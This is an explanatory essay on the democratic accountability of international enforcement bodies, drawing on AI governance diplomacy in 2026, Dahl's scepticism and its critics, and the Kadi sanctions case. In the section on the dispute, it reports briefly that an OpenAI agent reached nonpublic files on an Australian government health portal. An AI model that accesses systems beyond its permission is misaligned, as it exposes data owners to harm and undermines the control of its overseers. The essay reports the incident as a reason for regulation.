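# Can large international institutions with enforcement powers remain democratically accountable?

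## Enforcement, accountability and democracy above the state

An international institution is a standing body that states create by agreement, with its own organs and staff. Many collect information, host talks or give advice. A few have enforcement powers, meaning they may inspect, license, allocate a resource or impose penalties without seeking fresh consent each time. Hardly anyone votes for the officials who use these powers, and political theorists have long disagreed about whether those officials can be accountable to the people their decisions affect. Governments had the same disagreement about artificial intelligence (AI) at the United Nations (UN) in September 2026.

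### The dispute of September 2026

On 21 September Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched a joint appeal about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published, the signatories ask companies to submit their models to independent evaluation before release, and governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. They also ask UN member states to explore a new international institution that would set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

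Twenty-two leaders signed the Call at launch, representing twenty countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Leaders of other countries can still sign. The United States and China, home to most frontier developers, did not sign, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Britain and France were also missing from the launch list, and that the Call is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds.

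Some accounts made the proposal sound stronger than the signed text, which contains no promise of binding standards or checks. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reported that Støre himself compared the new body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. A Swiss report, cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, described an institution that would set binding standards and carry out checks.

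Two days after the launch, France, which held the Security Council presidency, convened the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, rejected any global regulator because "the American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf," according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. He told the other delegations to do the same for their own people. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused unnamed major powers of seeking "digital hegemony" and called on technology companies to submit to legal regulation and public oversight.

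Kratsios was making a claim about accountability as well as sovereignty. Americans can vote out a member of Congress who regulates AI badly, but not the head of a UN agency. His government had made a related point in February, when the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint forty experts to a new scientific panel on AI. The American delegate refused to "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, according to AP (2026). The panel writes reports and cannot compel anyone, so the objection makes most sense as a worry about mandate growth, in which an institution's subjects or powers expand after its founding. Kratsios voiced that worry directly when he warned the Council against a "drift towards global governance".

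The opposing argument starts from what happens without such an institution. In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, one of the signatories, confirmed that an agent from the American company OpenAI had reached nonpublic files on a government health statistics portal. A later review found that it had accessed no sensitive personal data. Australian voters can remove Albanese, but they have no vote over OpenAI or the officials who regulate it. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, argued at a summit in Barbados in November that power is moving from states to a small number of companies and individuals. If he is right, voters can lose control of decisions even when no international body makes them.

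Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, sees the whole argument as a distraction. He told cash.ch that a treaty would take years, and that the European Union and the United States could discipline the leading companies now by enforcing existing laws. He and Kratsios want very different amounts of regulation, but both would leave it to authorities that legislatures already oversee.

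Continuing diplomacy has not yet settled whether an international body would have its own enforcement powers or leave enforcement to national governments. Singapore's foreign minister proposed a UN framework convention on AI safeguards on 26 September, and by 23 November 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration asking the General Assembly to open negotiations. At the Barbados summit, Guterres asked states to begin discussing a shared framework for managing AI risks. On 24 November, one of the Assembly's main committees approved a Russian draft resolution supporting the scientific panel and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, by 79 votes to 57 with 42 abstentions, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The full Assembly will make the final decision on the resolution in December. It also plans an informal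 plenary on responsible AI for 15 December, which Biometric Update describes as a way to build support before the Global Dialogue meets again in May 2027.

### Four kinds of power

Inspecting, licensing, allocating and punishing often appear together in proposals, but they affect different people and go wrong in different ways.

*Inspecting* means going to look, as when a food safety officer walks into a restaurant kitchen, opens the fridges and writes a report. If the officer misses something, the diners suffer and may never learn why. The officer can also harm the restaurant by revealing its recipes.

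*Licensing* means that an activity may not begin until an authority permits it, as with a driving licence. An applicant harmed by a refusal knows about it and has good reason to complain, but a licence granted too easily harms strangers on the road who had no part in the procedure.

*Allocating* means dividing something scarce. When a school office has sixty places and a hundred applicants, every child it admits keeps another out. More evidence helps less here than in the kitchen, because the office must also choose whether to give priority to the nearest, the most able or the poorest children.

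*Punishing* means imposing a penalty for breaking a rule, as a traffic warden does with a parking fine. Because a penalty targets one identifiable person, legal systems usually require a stated charge, evidence and a chance to reply before imposing one, which is more than they require before an inspection.

The institution in the Call would hold little enforcement power when measured against these four. Setting standards is not enforcement, because a standard does not determine who must follow it, who checks compliance or what happens after a failure. Convening states leaves the decision to them. "Enabling verification" could mean inspection, or only giving governments the tools to check one another. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, went further in connection with a separate appeal, the Paris Call, arguing that companies should have to accept its principles before they gain access to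 markets. That would work much like a licence, but governments would issue it and no international body would be needed.

### Accountability and the delegation chain

Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. An arrangement that lacks information, questioning or consequences falls short of this. A restaurant inspector whose reports go into a public file is transparent, but becomes accountable only when a manager reads them, asks why nobody opened the second fridge, and can discipline the inspector if the answer is poor.

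The UN's Joint Inspection Unit shows that scrutiny can be separated from the power to impose consequences. According to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, the unit evaluates, inspects and investigates organisations across the UN system. Its written work identifies good practices, proposes benchmarks and shares information. The unit provides the information and much of the questioning, but it depends on others to act on what it has written.

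Accountability is democratic when officials answer to voters, either directly or through representatives whom voters can remove. Above the state, it almost always works through representatives, in what political scientists call a delegation chain. Suppose Norway joined an institution like the one in the Call, and the institution employed inspectors. Norwegian voters elect a parliament, which can remove the government with a vote of no confidence. The government appoints a delegate to the institution, whom it can instruct and recall. The delegate sits on a council of, say, thirty-five states, which chooses a director. The director hires the inspectors who count the chips in data centres.

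Each link in this chain gives authority to the next, which should explain its actions in return. Norwegians alone control the links as far as their delegate, but Norway is only one of thirty-five members of the council. Norwegians could replace their entire parliament over a botched inspection, and the same inspector could keep working because the other thirty-four governments were content.

How much control the voter in Bergen loses at that point depends on how many votes the council needs to act. Under consensus, Norway's delegate can block a decision the Norwegian public dislikes, but any other government can also block the correction of an old mistake. Majority voting lets the council correct its mistakes, but also lets it act against Norway's wishes. Neither rule gives Norwegians the control they have over their own food inspectors. Elections also reveal little about what voters want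 from an agency abroad, since people seldom choose a parliament on that issue and vote on taxes and hospitals instead. The American political scientist Robert Dahl argued that bodies at the end of such chains of delegation cannot be democratic at all.

Some chains of accountability do not start with voters. Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates both signed the Call through their foreign ministers, but elections cannot replace the government in either country. A council with such members may be accountable to all its member governments but only partly accountable to the people those governments represent.

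### Those who grant power and those it affects

In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005), the American political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane asked how powerful actors could be restrained in a world without a global democracy. They distinguished two models of accountability. In the delegation model, power-holders answer to those who granted them power, as the director answers to the council. In the participation model, they answer to those affected by their decisions, whether or not those people granted the power. The two groups overlap heavily within a democratic state, because most people who live under a law can also vote for the legislature, but they overlap less above the state. Accountability to people who are affected by a decision but did not grant the power is also called external accountability.

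A recent case shows that national regulation has the same gap. In June 2026 a US government directive required the American company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for eighteen days. Biometric Update notes that the episode raised questions about the evidence for the restriction and how anyone could have it reviewed. American officials answered, at least in principle, to American voters, but not to users in Nairobi or Warsaw. Kratsios's formula, under which each legislature regulates for its own people, provides for delegation but leaves out these foreign users.

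Grant and Keohane then listed seven mechanisms through which someone can hold a power-holder to account. The consequences in the table are typical ones.

| Mechanism | Who holds the power-holder to account | Typical consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | A superior in the same organisation | Dismissal, transfer, no promotion |
| Supervisory | Another organisation placed above it, such as a council of member states | Tighter instructions, a new director |
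| Fiscal | Those who pay | Audits, withheld funds |
| Legal | Courts | Annulment of a decision, damages |
| Market | Investors and customers | Lost custom, dearer capital |
| Peer | Organisations of the same kind | Poor evaluations, refusal to cooperate |
| Public reputational | The press, campaigners, the wider public | Lost standing |

The list shows how much restraint is possible without a world election, but restraint is separate from democracy, since none of the seven mechanisms requires voters. Fiscal accountability favours whoever pays most. If one country supplies a quarter of the budget, its legislature may have more influence over the director than a hundred poorer members combined. Market accountability hardly affects an inspectorate with no competitor, because those it inspects cannot go elsewhere. Legal accountability can protect an individual very well while the public has no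 say in the policy. An institution could do respectably on four or five of these mechanisms and still be remote from the voters in every member country.

### Five questions

Five questions bring these ideas to bear on a particular institution:

1. Who authorised the power?
2. Who can see its use?
3. Who can challenge a decision before someone independent?
4. Who can reverse the decision?
5. Who can remove the officials, or withdraw the power?

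A treaty that national parliaments have debated and ratified gives an institution firmer authorisation than a resolution agreed among diplomats. However, a loosely drafted mandate lets the institution acquire powers that no parliament considered. Inspectors' work is the hardest to make public because their files hold commercial and military secrets, so governments may see reports that their citizens never will.

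People can sometimes challenge an institution's decision without being able to get it reversed. An ombudsman may hear a complaint and find that the institution was wrong, but have no authority to annul the decision. Full independent review requires a court or an official who did not take the original decision, and someone who is bound to act on the result. A council may be able to dismiss a director quickly, but taking back the institution's power means amending a treaty, often with the agreement of most of its members. A single state can usually leave, but the institution carries on without it and may still affect its people.

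The UN's scientific panel on AI is an easy first test. The General Assembly created it by resolution in 2025 and appointed its members for terms that end on 11 February 2029, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The panel must issue an annual report, so its work is visible, although the United States complained that the selection of its members was not transparent. Critics can argue with its scientific assessments, but there is little else to challenge or reverse. If the Assembly dislikes the results, it can decline to reappoint the experts. These weak checks may be enough for a body that only publishes assessments, but they would be alarming for one that could close a data centre.

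Each answer also requires checking which voters stand behind it, as the committee vote of 24 November shows. The draft passed with the support of 79 of the 178 governments that took part, less than half, because abstentions do not count under the Assembly's rules. India and Brazil were among the 79, and their citizens can vote their governments out. North Korea, a co-sponsor, also voted in favour, and its vote counted as much as India's even though its citizens cannot remove their government.

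## The argument that large international institutions cannot be democratic

Even if every government in the UN General Assembly had won a fair election, voters would still be far removed from any official the Assembly appointed. The Yale political scientist Robert Dahl thought that this distance ruled out democracy. He made the case in "A Democratic Dilemma", which Political Science Quarterly (1994) published soon after the Maastricht Treaty created the European Union (EU). He returned to it in *Can international organizations be democratic?* (1999), where he concluded that an international organization "is not and probably cannot be a democracy".

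The "probably" matters, because it makes the claim a forecast about political conditions. Some of those conditions look much harder to change than others.

### Dahl's argument, step by step

Pereira (2015), in *Ceticismo versus cosmopolitismo*, reports that Dahl saw democracy both as popular control over government decisions and as a system of fundamental rights. Dahl (1998) argues in *On Democracy* that a country needs several institutions to provide both, including elected representatives, frequent and fair elections, free expression, independent sources of information, freedom to form parties and associations, and political rights for all adults. A club or a village can manage with fewer because its members can meet and decide most things themselves.

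The argument starts from Dahl's view that larger political units generally deal better with large problems but leave each citizen with less influence. He saw no escape from this dilemma. A fishing village, for example, can set the rules for its own pond at a meeting where anyone may speak, but it cannot stop a factory in another country from polluting the river that feeds the pond. An authority covering the whole river could, but each villager would have only a tiny say in its decisions. The Greek city-states had assemblies but lost their independence to bigger powers, and Venice, the last great city republic, fell to Napoleon in 1797.

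Dahl explained the loss of influence with arithmetic, which he called the law of time and numbers. If ten thousand citizens each speak for ten minutes, their meeting lasts more than two hundred eight-hour days. Electing representatives avoids such a meeting, but representatives don't have time to hear everyone either. When Dahl wrote, an average district of the US House of Representatives held more than 400,000 adults. A member who gave each of them ten minutes, working eight hours a day, every day of the year, would need over twenty years.

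Citizens of large units therefore have to delegate through longer chains of officials, and the officials at each link use discretion that those who delegated to them cannot fully supervise. Dahl added that citizens struggle to control foreign policy even in old and stable democracies. He saw no reason to expect them to do better in an institution where their government is one member among many.

Dahl also thought that citizens could control an international institution as well as they control their own government only if they cared about its decisions roughly as much as they care about national ones. Politicians and journalists would have to debate the alternatives in public, and parties or candidates would have to compete for offices that mattered. The people elected would have to control the institution's staff about as well as national legislatures and executives control theirs.

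People who lose a vote in their own country usually accept the result, partly because they share an identity and political habits with the winners. Dahl expected that an international institution would need something similar before losing countries would accept its decisions, and he thought this could take generations to develop.

He considered it highly unlikely that all these conditions would be met. Without them, ministers, diplomats, officials and business leaders would settle matters by bargaining with one another. Such bargaining also happens inside democracies, but there the bargainers have to consider public opinion because of the next election. In a lecture at Siena, *The Past and the Future of Democracy*, Dahl (1999) predicted that international bargaining would continue within "extremely wide limits" set by treaties.

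Dahl did not propose abolishing international institutions. As Dayican, Denters and van der Kolk note, he wanted citizens to have real control over smaller matters close to their daily lives, so that the growth of larger units would not leave them feeling powerless. Such control would compensate voters for the control they had lost, but it would not make the larger institution answer to them.

### What the numbers say about size

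The claim about size is the easiest to check. The table compares a hypothetical elected world assembly of 1,000 members with three existing chambers, using rounded recent populations that include children. The last column applies Dahl's exercise of ten minutes per person, eight hours a day, every day of the year.

| Elected chamber | Population | Seats | People per seat | Time to meet everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
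| Iceland's parliament | 0.39 million | 63 | 6,200 | 129 days |
| European Parliament | 450 million | 720 | 0.6 million | 36 years |
| India's lower house | 1.46 billion | 543 | 2.7 million | 153 years |
| Imagined world assembly | 8.2 billion | 1,000 | 8.2 million | 468 years |

A world representative would have about thirteen times as many constituents as a member of the European Parliament and three times as many as a member of India's lower house. Existing national democracies differ far more than this, since an Indian member has more than four hundred times as many constituents as an Icelandic one. Indian voters still removed their national government in 1977 and 2014, although hardly any of them had ever spoken to their representative.

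Small size does not guarantee participation either. Dahl himself cites a study of 1,129 town meetings in Vermont, all in towns with fewer than 4,500 residents. On average, 19 per cent of eligible voters attended and 7 per cent spoke.

The figures therefore support the claim that each person's influence shrinks as the political unit grows, but they show no size at which democracy becomes impossible. India has national parties that compete for one government, courts that can check it, and newspapers and broadcasters that report on it daily, none of which exist for the world as a whole. India also has many languages, so a common language cannot be essential to democracy. Dahl's argument depends much more on the lack of global parties and public debate than on the number of people per seat.

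Seats in the imagined assembly would also be hard to divide fairly among countries, even if the world were much smaller. If seats were strictly proportional to population, India would hold about 178, China about 172 and the United States about 42, while Norway and dozens of other countries would have none. Guaranteeing every country at least one seat would make votes in those small countries count for more than votes in India. Dahl doubted that any system could treat all voters equally and also stop large countries from steadily outvoting small ones.

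The economist James Tobin saw the same difficulty in how international institutions are funded. In *A comment on Dahl's skepticism*, printed in the same 1999 volume as Dahl's chapter, he pointed out that the countries whose contributions sustain the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) would never let China run them. He thought members would be unlikely to accept votes in proportion to population, even if all of them were democracies.

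The table also flatters most international institutions, which have no elected assembly at all.

### An enforcer with no rival and no exit

A separate argument concerns enforcers that make mistakes or fall under a faction's control. Tobin took its central idea from the economist Albert Hirschman. Customers of a bad bakery can complain, which Hirschman called voice, or buy bread elsewhere, which he called exit. Customers who can leave easily have less need for a say in how the baker runs the shop. Tobin thought the same of international institutions, provided that leaving is not too hard and that rivals exist or could be set up.

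A global enforcer may have to fail that test to work, because a limit on dangerous weapons achieves little if a government can escape it by resigning its membership. Preventing governments from leaving makes the limit effective, but people must then rely entirely on voice to correct errors, and if Dahl is right, they lack voice above the state.

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant preferred a federation of free states to a single world state. He thought that laws lose force as a government's territory expands, and that a world state would become a soulless despotism and finally collapse into anarchy.

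The American economist Bryan Caplan proposed a more exact mechanism for this worry in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008). He observed that totalitarian governments had often softened after a leader died and the successors changed course, partly because they could see richer and freer countries abroad. A totalitarian world government might last much longer because there would be no such countries for its leaders to see. Caplan guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance of one arising within a thousand years and then surviving for at least another thousand, though this figure carries less weight than the mechanism. He also feared that exaggerated warnings about other catastrophes might persuade people to accept a world government.

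The investor Peter Thiel applied that fear to AI in a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist. Thiel said proposals for global control of compute, the computing power used to train or run AI systems, would lead to a world government that recorded every keystroke. He wondered whether this would be worse than the danger it was meant to prevent. Thiel did not show that controlling compute requires a world government, but he did identify a real difficulty, since an institution that regulates only one subject may still need to monitor a great many places to enforce its rules.

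International institutions have already become harder to escape, at least for some states. *The Contingent Legitimacy of Multilateralism* (Keohane 2006) argues that twentieth-century institutions were acceptable largely because states could avoid them. Mexico stayed out of the main trade agreement until 1986, and during the Cold War a veto usually protected a country from the Security Council. The Council became much more active after the Cold War. It began 15 peacekeeping operations between 1991 and 1993, compared with 17 in the previous 46 years. Of the resolutions it passed between 1946 and 2002 under the part of the UN Charter that lets it bind states, 93 per cent came after the Cold War ended. Keohane notes that powerful states could still expect to block action they strongly opposed, but weaker ones could not. The realistic danger may therefore be an institution that only powerful states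 can escape.

A body with one task and no army is much less frightening than the world states that Kant and Caplan imagined. An inspectorate with the power to enter chemical plants in every country, for example, could not arrest its critics, censor the press or abolish a state. If a faction captured it, governments would still have armies, courts and budgets to resist with. The lack of exit would matter only within its mandate, but it could matter a great deal there, because a company refused a licence by the only authority in the world cannot apply to another.

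Most of Dahl's premises apply almost fully to an inspectorate with a narrow mandate. Voters delegate fewer powers to it, but as many steps of delegation separate them from it as from a broader body, and they may pay it even less attention. The mandate also has to stay narrow. Caplan's and Thiel's fears depend on the mandate growing, as did the American warning to the Security Council in September 2026.

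### Judging by how democracies really work

In *Is there a 'Democratic Deficit' in World Politics?* (2004), the American political scientist Andrew Moravcsik accepted much of this description but objected to the standard. No government meets the ideal of equal, informed and active citizens, so any international institution measured against that ideal will fail. Moravcsik proposed comparing international institutions with what established democracies actually do.

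Those democracies keep many decisions away from voters. They leave the approval of medicines to experts because few citizens have the time to judge trial results. They let courts protect minorities because a majority cannot be trusted to restrain itself. They shield some officials from pressure because a small group with a lot to gain often outmanoeuvres a large public whose members each have little at stake. Moravcsik argued that an international institution deserves the benefit of the doubt when it performs about as well as the national arrangements it partly replaces.

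This is a good reply to the premise about public knowledge. Most voters could not explain how their central bank sets interest rates, and few people call a country undemocratic for that reason. Dahl's own Siena lecture partly supports this reply. In surveys across the European Community from 1973 to 1992, 17 per cent of people discussed politics frequently and 34 per cent never did. From surveys in Germany and the Netherlands, Dahl inferred that people value democracy mainly for the rights and opportunities it gives them, whether or not they use them.

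The comparison with central banks is weaker for one of those rights, the right to dismiss the people in charge. A national parliament can usually change its central bank's powers by passing a law, whereas changing an international institution's powers requires amending a treaty. Moravcsik regards the high thresholds for amendment as a protection against rash action, but they also make old mistakes harder to correct.

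Moravcsik also defended the EU partly by pointing out how little it could do on its own. It had no police or army, little capacity to investigate, and revenue capped at about 1.3 per cent of its members' combined economic output. An institution with strong enforcement powers would not have all those limits. Moravcsik himself cautioned against extending his optimistic finding about Europe too hastily to other institutions.

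### Whether such institutions can improve democracy at home

*Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism* (Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik, 2009) argues that joining an international institution can make a country more democratic. It takes democracy to mean a people's ability to govern itself "on due reflection, over the long run", which requires more than elections and majority votes.

Keohane and colleagues' best-known argument is that international institutions can help governments resist special interests. A tariff on sugar might earn ten growers a million euros each and cost ten million shoppers two euros each. The shoppers would lose twice as much as the growers gain, but only the growers would hire a lobbyist. A trade agreement that forbids the tariff helps a minister refuse the growers. Keohane and colleagues also argued that international courts can protect minorities whom a national majority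 neglects, and that expert bodies can make governments support their claims with evidence.

They also had an answer to Dahl's trade-off between size and influence. A country that accepts outside rules gives up some freedom at home and gains influence over what other countries do. If Norwegians let inspectors into their laboratories, they would get inspections of foreign laboratories, over which they previously had no control. Whether they gain more than they lose depends on how much the foreign laboratories threaten them. The argument is strongest for dangers that cross borders, because voters cannot control those through national elections.

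In the working-paper version, Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik (2007) listed three more familiar defences: that member governments control most international institutions and answer to their own voters, that parliaments have usually consented to the treaties and can withdraw that consent, and that cooperation achieves things no country could achieve alone. The second defence is much weaker for an institution that can enforce its rules only if no member leaves. The three scholars accepted that some institutions damage democracy and that the gains they described can come with reduced public participation.

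In *Multilateralism and Democracy*, Gartzke and Naoi (2011) denied that other benefits can make up for lost representation. They argued that a government without representation is not a democracy, even if it protects minorities and weighs evidence carefully. They also accused Keohane and his co-authors of confusing better results with better democracy. An unelected body that lowers the price of sugar, for example, helps shoppers without giving them any power.

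Gartzke and Naoi also doubted that special interests would limit themselves to national politics. Groups that influence a national ministry have good reason to try to influence an international institution once its decisions affect them. They cited research showing that campaign contributions from financial firms had influenced how members of the US Congress voted on IMF funding, and that private lenders had shaped the conditions of IMF loans. Other studies examined the use of foreign aid to buy votes in the International Whaling Commission. Voters can punish a politician who takes such money but have no similar way to punish an international official.

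Most of this evidence comes from bodies that hand out money or decide who may use a resource, so it is weaker evidence about an inspectorate that only reports what it finds. Those decisions create clear winners and losers, so they probably attract more lobbying than inspection does.

Gartzke and Naoi considered limiting lobbying by restricting an institution to tasks that benefit everyone and redistribute little. But the institution would then have little power to overcome special interests inside its member states, which Keohane and his co-authors claimed was one of the main benefits of international institutions. This objection counts heavily against using international institutions to reform domestic politics, but much less against a body set up to find hidden weapons, because overcoming those interests is not its purpose.

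### A lower standard, or a more ambitious design

Two other groups of writers accept that today's institutions are not democratic. One proposes judging them by a different test, and the other wants to build the democracy they lack.

Keohane, who belongs to the first group, saw no prospect of global democracy, because people are loyal mostly to their own countries and there is no worldwide public whose members talk to each other through common institutions. But institutions that can coerce people still need some justification, and he and the philosopher Allen Buchanan offered one in "The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions" (2006).

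Buchanan and Keohane asked when an institution has the right to make rules and penalize those who break them. They argued that it must have the continuing consent of democratic states, respect the most basic human rights, provide benefits that a feasible alternative would not, and broadly keep to its own stated procedures and goals. It must also release enough information for outsiders to check whether it meets these conditions, and let critics contest the terms on which it is held accountable.

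An inspectorate with no elected officials could pass this test. It would have to publish its methods, correct proven errors and keep the support of democratic governments. Needing that support would link it weakly to voters, and journalists and campaign groups could use the published information to scrutinize it. But an institution can be legitimate by this standard while ordinary citizens have almost no way to change its policy. Buchanan and Keohane deliberately lowered the requirement, so an institution that passes their test does not refute Dahl's argument.

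The British political theorist David Held and the Italian scholar Daniele Archibugi thought international institutions could be held to a higher democratic standard, and called their programme cosmopolitan democracy. Pereira explains that Held believed globalisation had already moved important decisions from national governments to international institutions, and that democracy had to extend to those institutions. In *Democracy and the Global Order* (1995), Held proposed regional parliaments, cross-border referendums, international courts with compulsory jurisdiction and, eventually, an assembly of democratic peoples alongside the UN's existing bodies.

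*La democracia cosmopolita* (2004) sets out the programme's assumptions, including that democracy is a process rather than a fixed set of procedures and that democratic states do not automatically behave well abroad. If democracy is a process, an institution can become somewhat more democratic without first meeting every condition on Dahl's list. National democracies developed this way, since most had elected parliaments long before women could vote.

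An elected assembly would help with two of the five questions, because voters would have a more direct part in authorising power and removing those who hold it. It would do little by itself to create an informed public, and elections in authoritarian member states might offer no real choice. It could also make the problem of exit worse, because the more power a world assembly held, the closer it would come to the single centre that Kant and Caplan feared. A weak assembly with a narrow remit would avoid that danger but give voters little reason to follow what it does.

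### What each side should expect to find

The useful evidence in this dispute concerns what happens after a mistake, a change in public opinion or an attempt to use a power more widely. Finding an international inspector whom voters cannot directly dismiss proves little, because both sides expect that.

If Dahl is right, officials will settle the important questions among themselves even in an institution that has an elected parliament, and elections will seldom change its decisions. National parliaments will debate a treaty when they ratify it and then lose track of how the institution uses its powers. Gartzke and Naoi would add that organised interests will gain influence, especially where licences or money are at stake, and that the rules will constrain weak countries more than strong ones. Caplan and Thiel would expect the mandate to grow, with each new danger used to justify extending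 it.

Moravcsik and his co-authors should expect large international institutions to work more like a well-run national agency. A person or company harmed by an error should be able to get an independent review and have the decision reversed without waiting for a treaty amendment. Member governments should be able to restrain officials through budgets and appointments. The institution should stay within any narrow limits its treaty sets, and it should sometimes rule against powerful governments and industries.

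A narrow mandate should help most by limiting mandate growth and the damage that one captured institution can do. Evidence that narrow institutions also correct their errors faster than broad ones would strengthen the case for limiting mandates. But if a broad institution with courts and an elected parliament corrects its errors better, those checks probably matter more than the number of tasks it has.

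## The Security Council's sanctions lists and the Kadi case

In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of suspected supporters of al-Qaida, and banks in every member state had to freeze his money. The committee gave him no hearing and showed him no evidence. He stayed on the list for eleven years. He got the independent review that Moravcsik and his co-authors would expect, but only after European judges ruled that the EU could not lawfully freeze his money in this way.

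### How a name gets onto the list

The Security Council has fifteen members, five of which are permanent and have a veto, and the UN Charter obliges every member state to carry out the Council's binding decisions. The Council can impose sanctions on whole countries, for instance for breaching nuclear obligations. In resolution 1267 (1999), it ordered states to freeze the funds of the Taliban, who governed most of Afghanistan and were sheltering Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaida. The resolution also created a committee of all the Council's members to run the sanctions.

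A listing begins when a government sends the committee a name and its reasons. Under the current guidelines, members have ten working days to object, and if none does, the name goes on the list. UN staff then have three working days to notify the countries where the person lives and holds citizenship, according to the Charity & Security Network, and they publish a summary of the reasons online. The person learns of the decision only afterwards. Secrecy makes sense at first, because someone who knew a freeze was coming would move the money, but that reason does not justify years without a hearing.

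Every state must freeze a listed person's assets and stop the person from crossing its borders or buying arms. The Council calls these measures preventive, so the government proposing the listing does not have to meet the standard of proof for a criminal conviction. Someone who cannot use a bank account would find it hard to tell the measures from a punishment.

Even the basic details that banks use to decide whose accounts to freeze can be wrong. According to the United Nations' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Amends One Entry* (2026), the committee changed a Ugandan woman's recorded date of birth by seven years in July 2026, more than three months after listing her.

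The committee's mandate grew quickly. In December 2000 the Council extended the freeze from the Taliban to bin Laden and his associates. In January 2002 it dropped the link with Afghanistan, so that the committee could list people anywhere in the world for an unlimited time. In 2015 the Council added supporters of Islamic State. The committee has only ever had powers over terrorism, but this narrow mandate did not lighten the penalty for the people on the list.

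### Kadi's eleven years

The committee listed Kadi on 17 October 2001. Two days later the European Commission added his name to the EU regulation that made the freeze binding on banks in all EU countries. The Security Council did not create a general exemption for basic expenses such as food, rent and legal fees until December 2002.

At that time a listed person could not petition the committee directly. A government had to do it for them, so the process helped people whose governments were willing. In November 2001 the committee listed three Swedish citizens of Somali origin. After an outcry in Sweden, the government took up their case, and by August 2002 two of the three were off the list. The delegation chain worked for them, at least in part. Kadi had no comparable public support, so he went to the EU courts, which routinely review the actions of the EU's own institutions.

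Kadi lost at first. In 2005 the Court of First Instance reasoned that judging the EU regulation would mean indirectly judging the Security Council. It thought it could do so only to check whether the Security Council had broken one of the few rules of international law that no treaty can override, and it found no such breach.

The European Court of Justice overturned that ruling on 3 September 2008. The judges said that they were reviewing only the EU's regulation and that every EU law must respect fundamental rights, including one that carries out a UN obligation. The EU had never told Kadi why it was freezing his money, so he could not answer the case against him and no court could check it. The judges annulled the regulation as it applied to him, but left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could fix its procedure.

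The Commission then obtained a short summary of the UN committee's reasons, sent it to Kadi, read his reply and listed him again in November 2008. The committee alleged, among other things, that he had helped to found a charity linked to al-Qaida and had owned firms in Albania that passed money to extremists. Kadi denied the allegations and asked for the evidence, but the Commission had none to give him. He sued again and won in 2010. The lower court, now called the General Court, questioned whether a freeze of almost ten years was still preventive. The Commission, the Council of the EU and Britain appealed.

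The UN committee removed Kadi from the list on 5 October 2012, while the appeals were still pending. The Court of Justice still decided the appeals, ruling in his favour on 18 July 2013. It found the allegation about the Albanian firms too vague to answer. The other allegations were specific enough, but nobody had produced any evidence for them. For future cases, the court said that EU authorities must be able to substantiate at least one reason sufficient by itself to support a listing.

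A federal court in Washington took a different view of Kadi, upholding the United States' own sanctions against him in 2012. The United States did not lift them until November 2014.

### The Ombudsperson

Kadi left the UN list through a procedure that did not exist when he was put on it. In resolution 1904 (2009), the Council created an independent Ombudsperson to handle requests for removal. Listed people can apply directly and do not need a lawyer, according to the United Nations' *For Future Petitioners*. The Ombudsperson collects information from governments, interviews the petitioner and reports to the committee.

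At first, removing a name still required consensus, so any one of the fifteen governments on the committee could keep a person on the list, whatever the Ombudsperson had found. Resolution 1989 reversed this rule in June 2011. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the sanctions now end 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all fifteen members agree to keep them. A member that opposes removal can have the question referred to the full Council, where the permanent members have vetoes. During the five-year term of the first Ombudsperson, the Canadian judge Kimberly Prost, the committee never overruled a recommendation and no member asked for a referral.

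Yassine Chekkouri's recent petition to be removed from the list took fourteen months. It went to the committee in June 2023. The Ombudsperson spent six months gathering information and another four on interviews and his report, which he presented on 21 June 2024. The committee removed Chekkouri on 23 August. In another case that summer, the committee refused the petition on the same day it heard the report.

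The latest full count comes from Richard Malanjum, a former chief justice of Malaysia who was then the Ombudsperson, in *Lettre datée du 28 mars 2025, adressée à la Présidente* (2025). By 28 March 2025 the office had accepted 112 petitions. Of the 105 that had completed the procedure, the committee had granted 72 and refused 33. It had removed four other petitioners before the procedure ended, one had withdrawn, and two cases were pending. The 72 successful petitions took 67 people and 28 organisations off the list. The committee granted at least one more, on 9 June 2025 (United Nations, *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry*, 2025).

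A success rate of more than two thirds does not mean that two thirds of the listings were mistakes, because people with good cases are more likely to apply and the Ombudsperson asks only whether there is a reasonable and credible basis for keeping the person on the list today. A man who financed al-Qaida in 2001 and later broke with it can therefore succeed. Because the test covers only the present, nobody reviews the original decision. Malanjum (2024) wrote in *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson addressed to the President* that petitioners did not have due process when they were listed.

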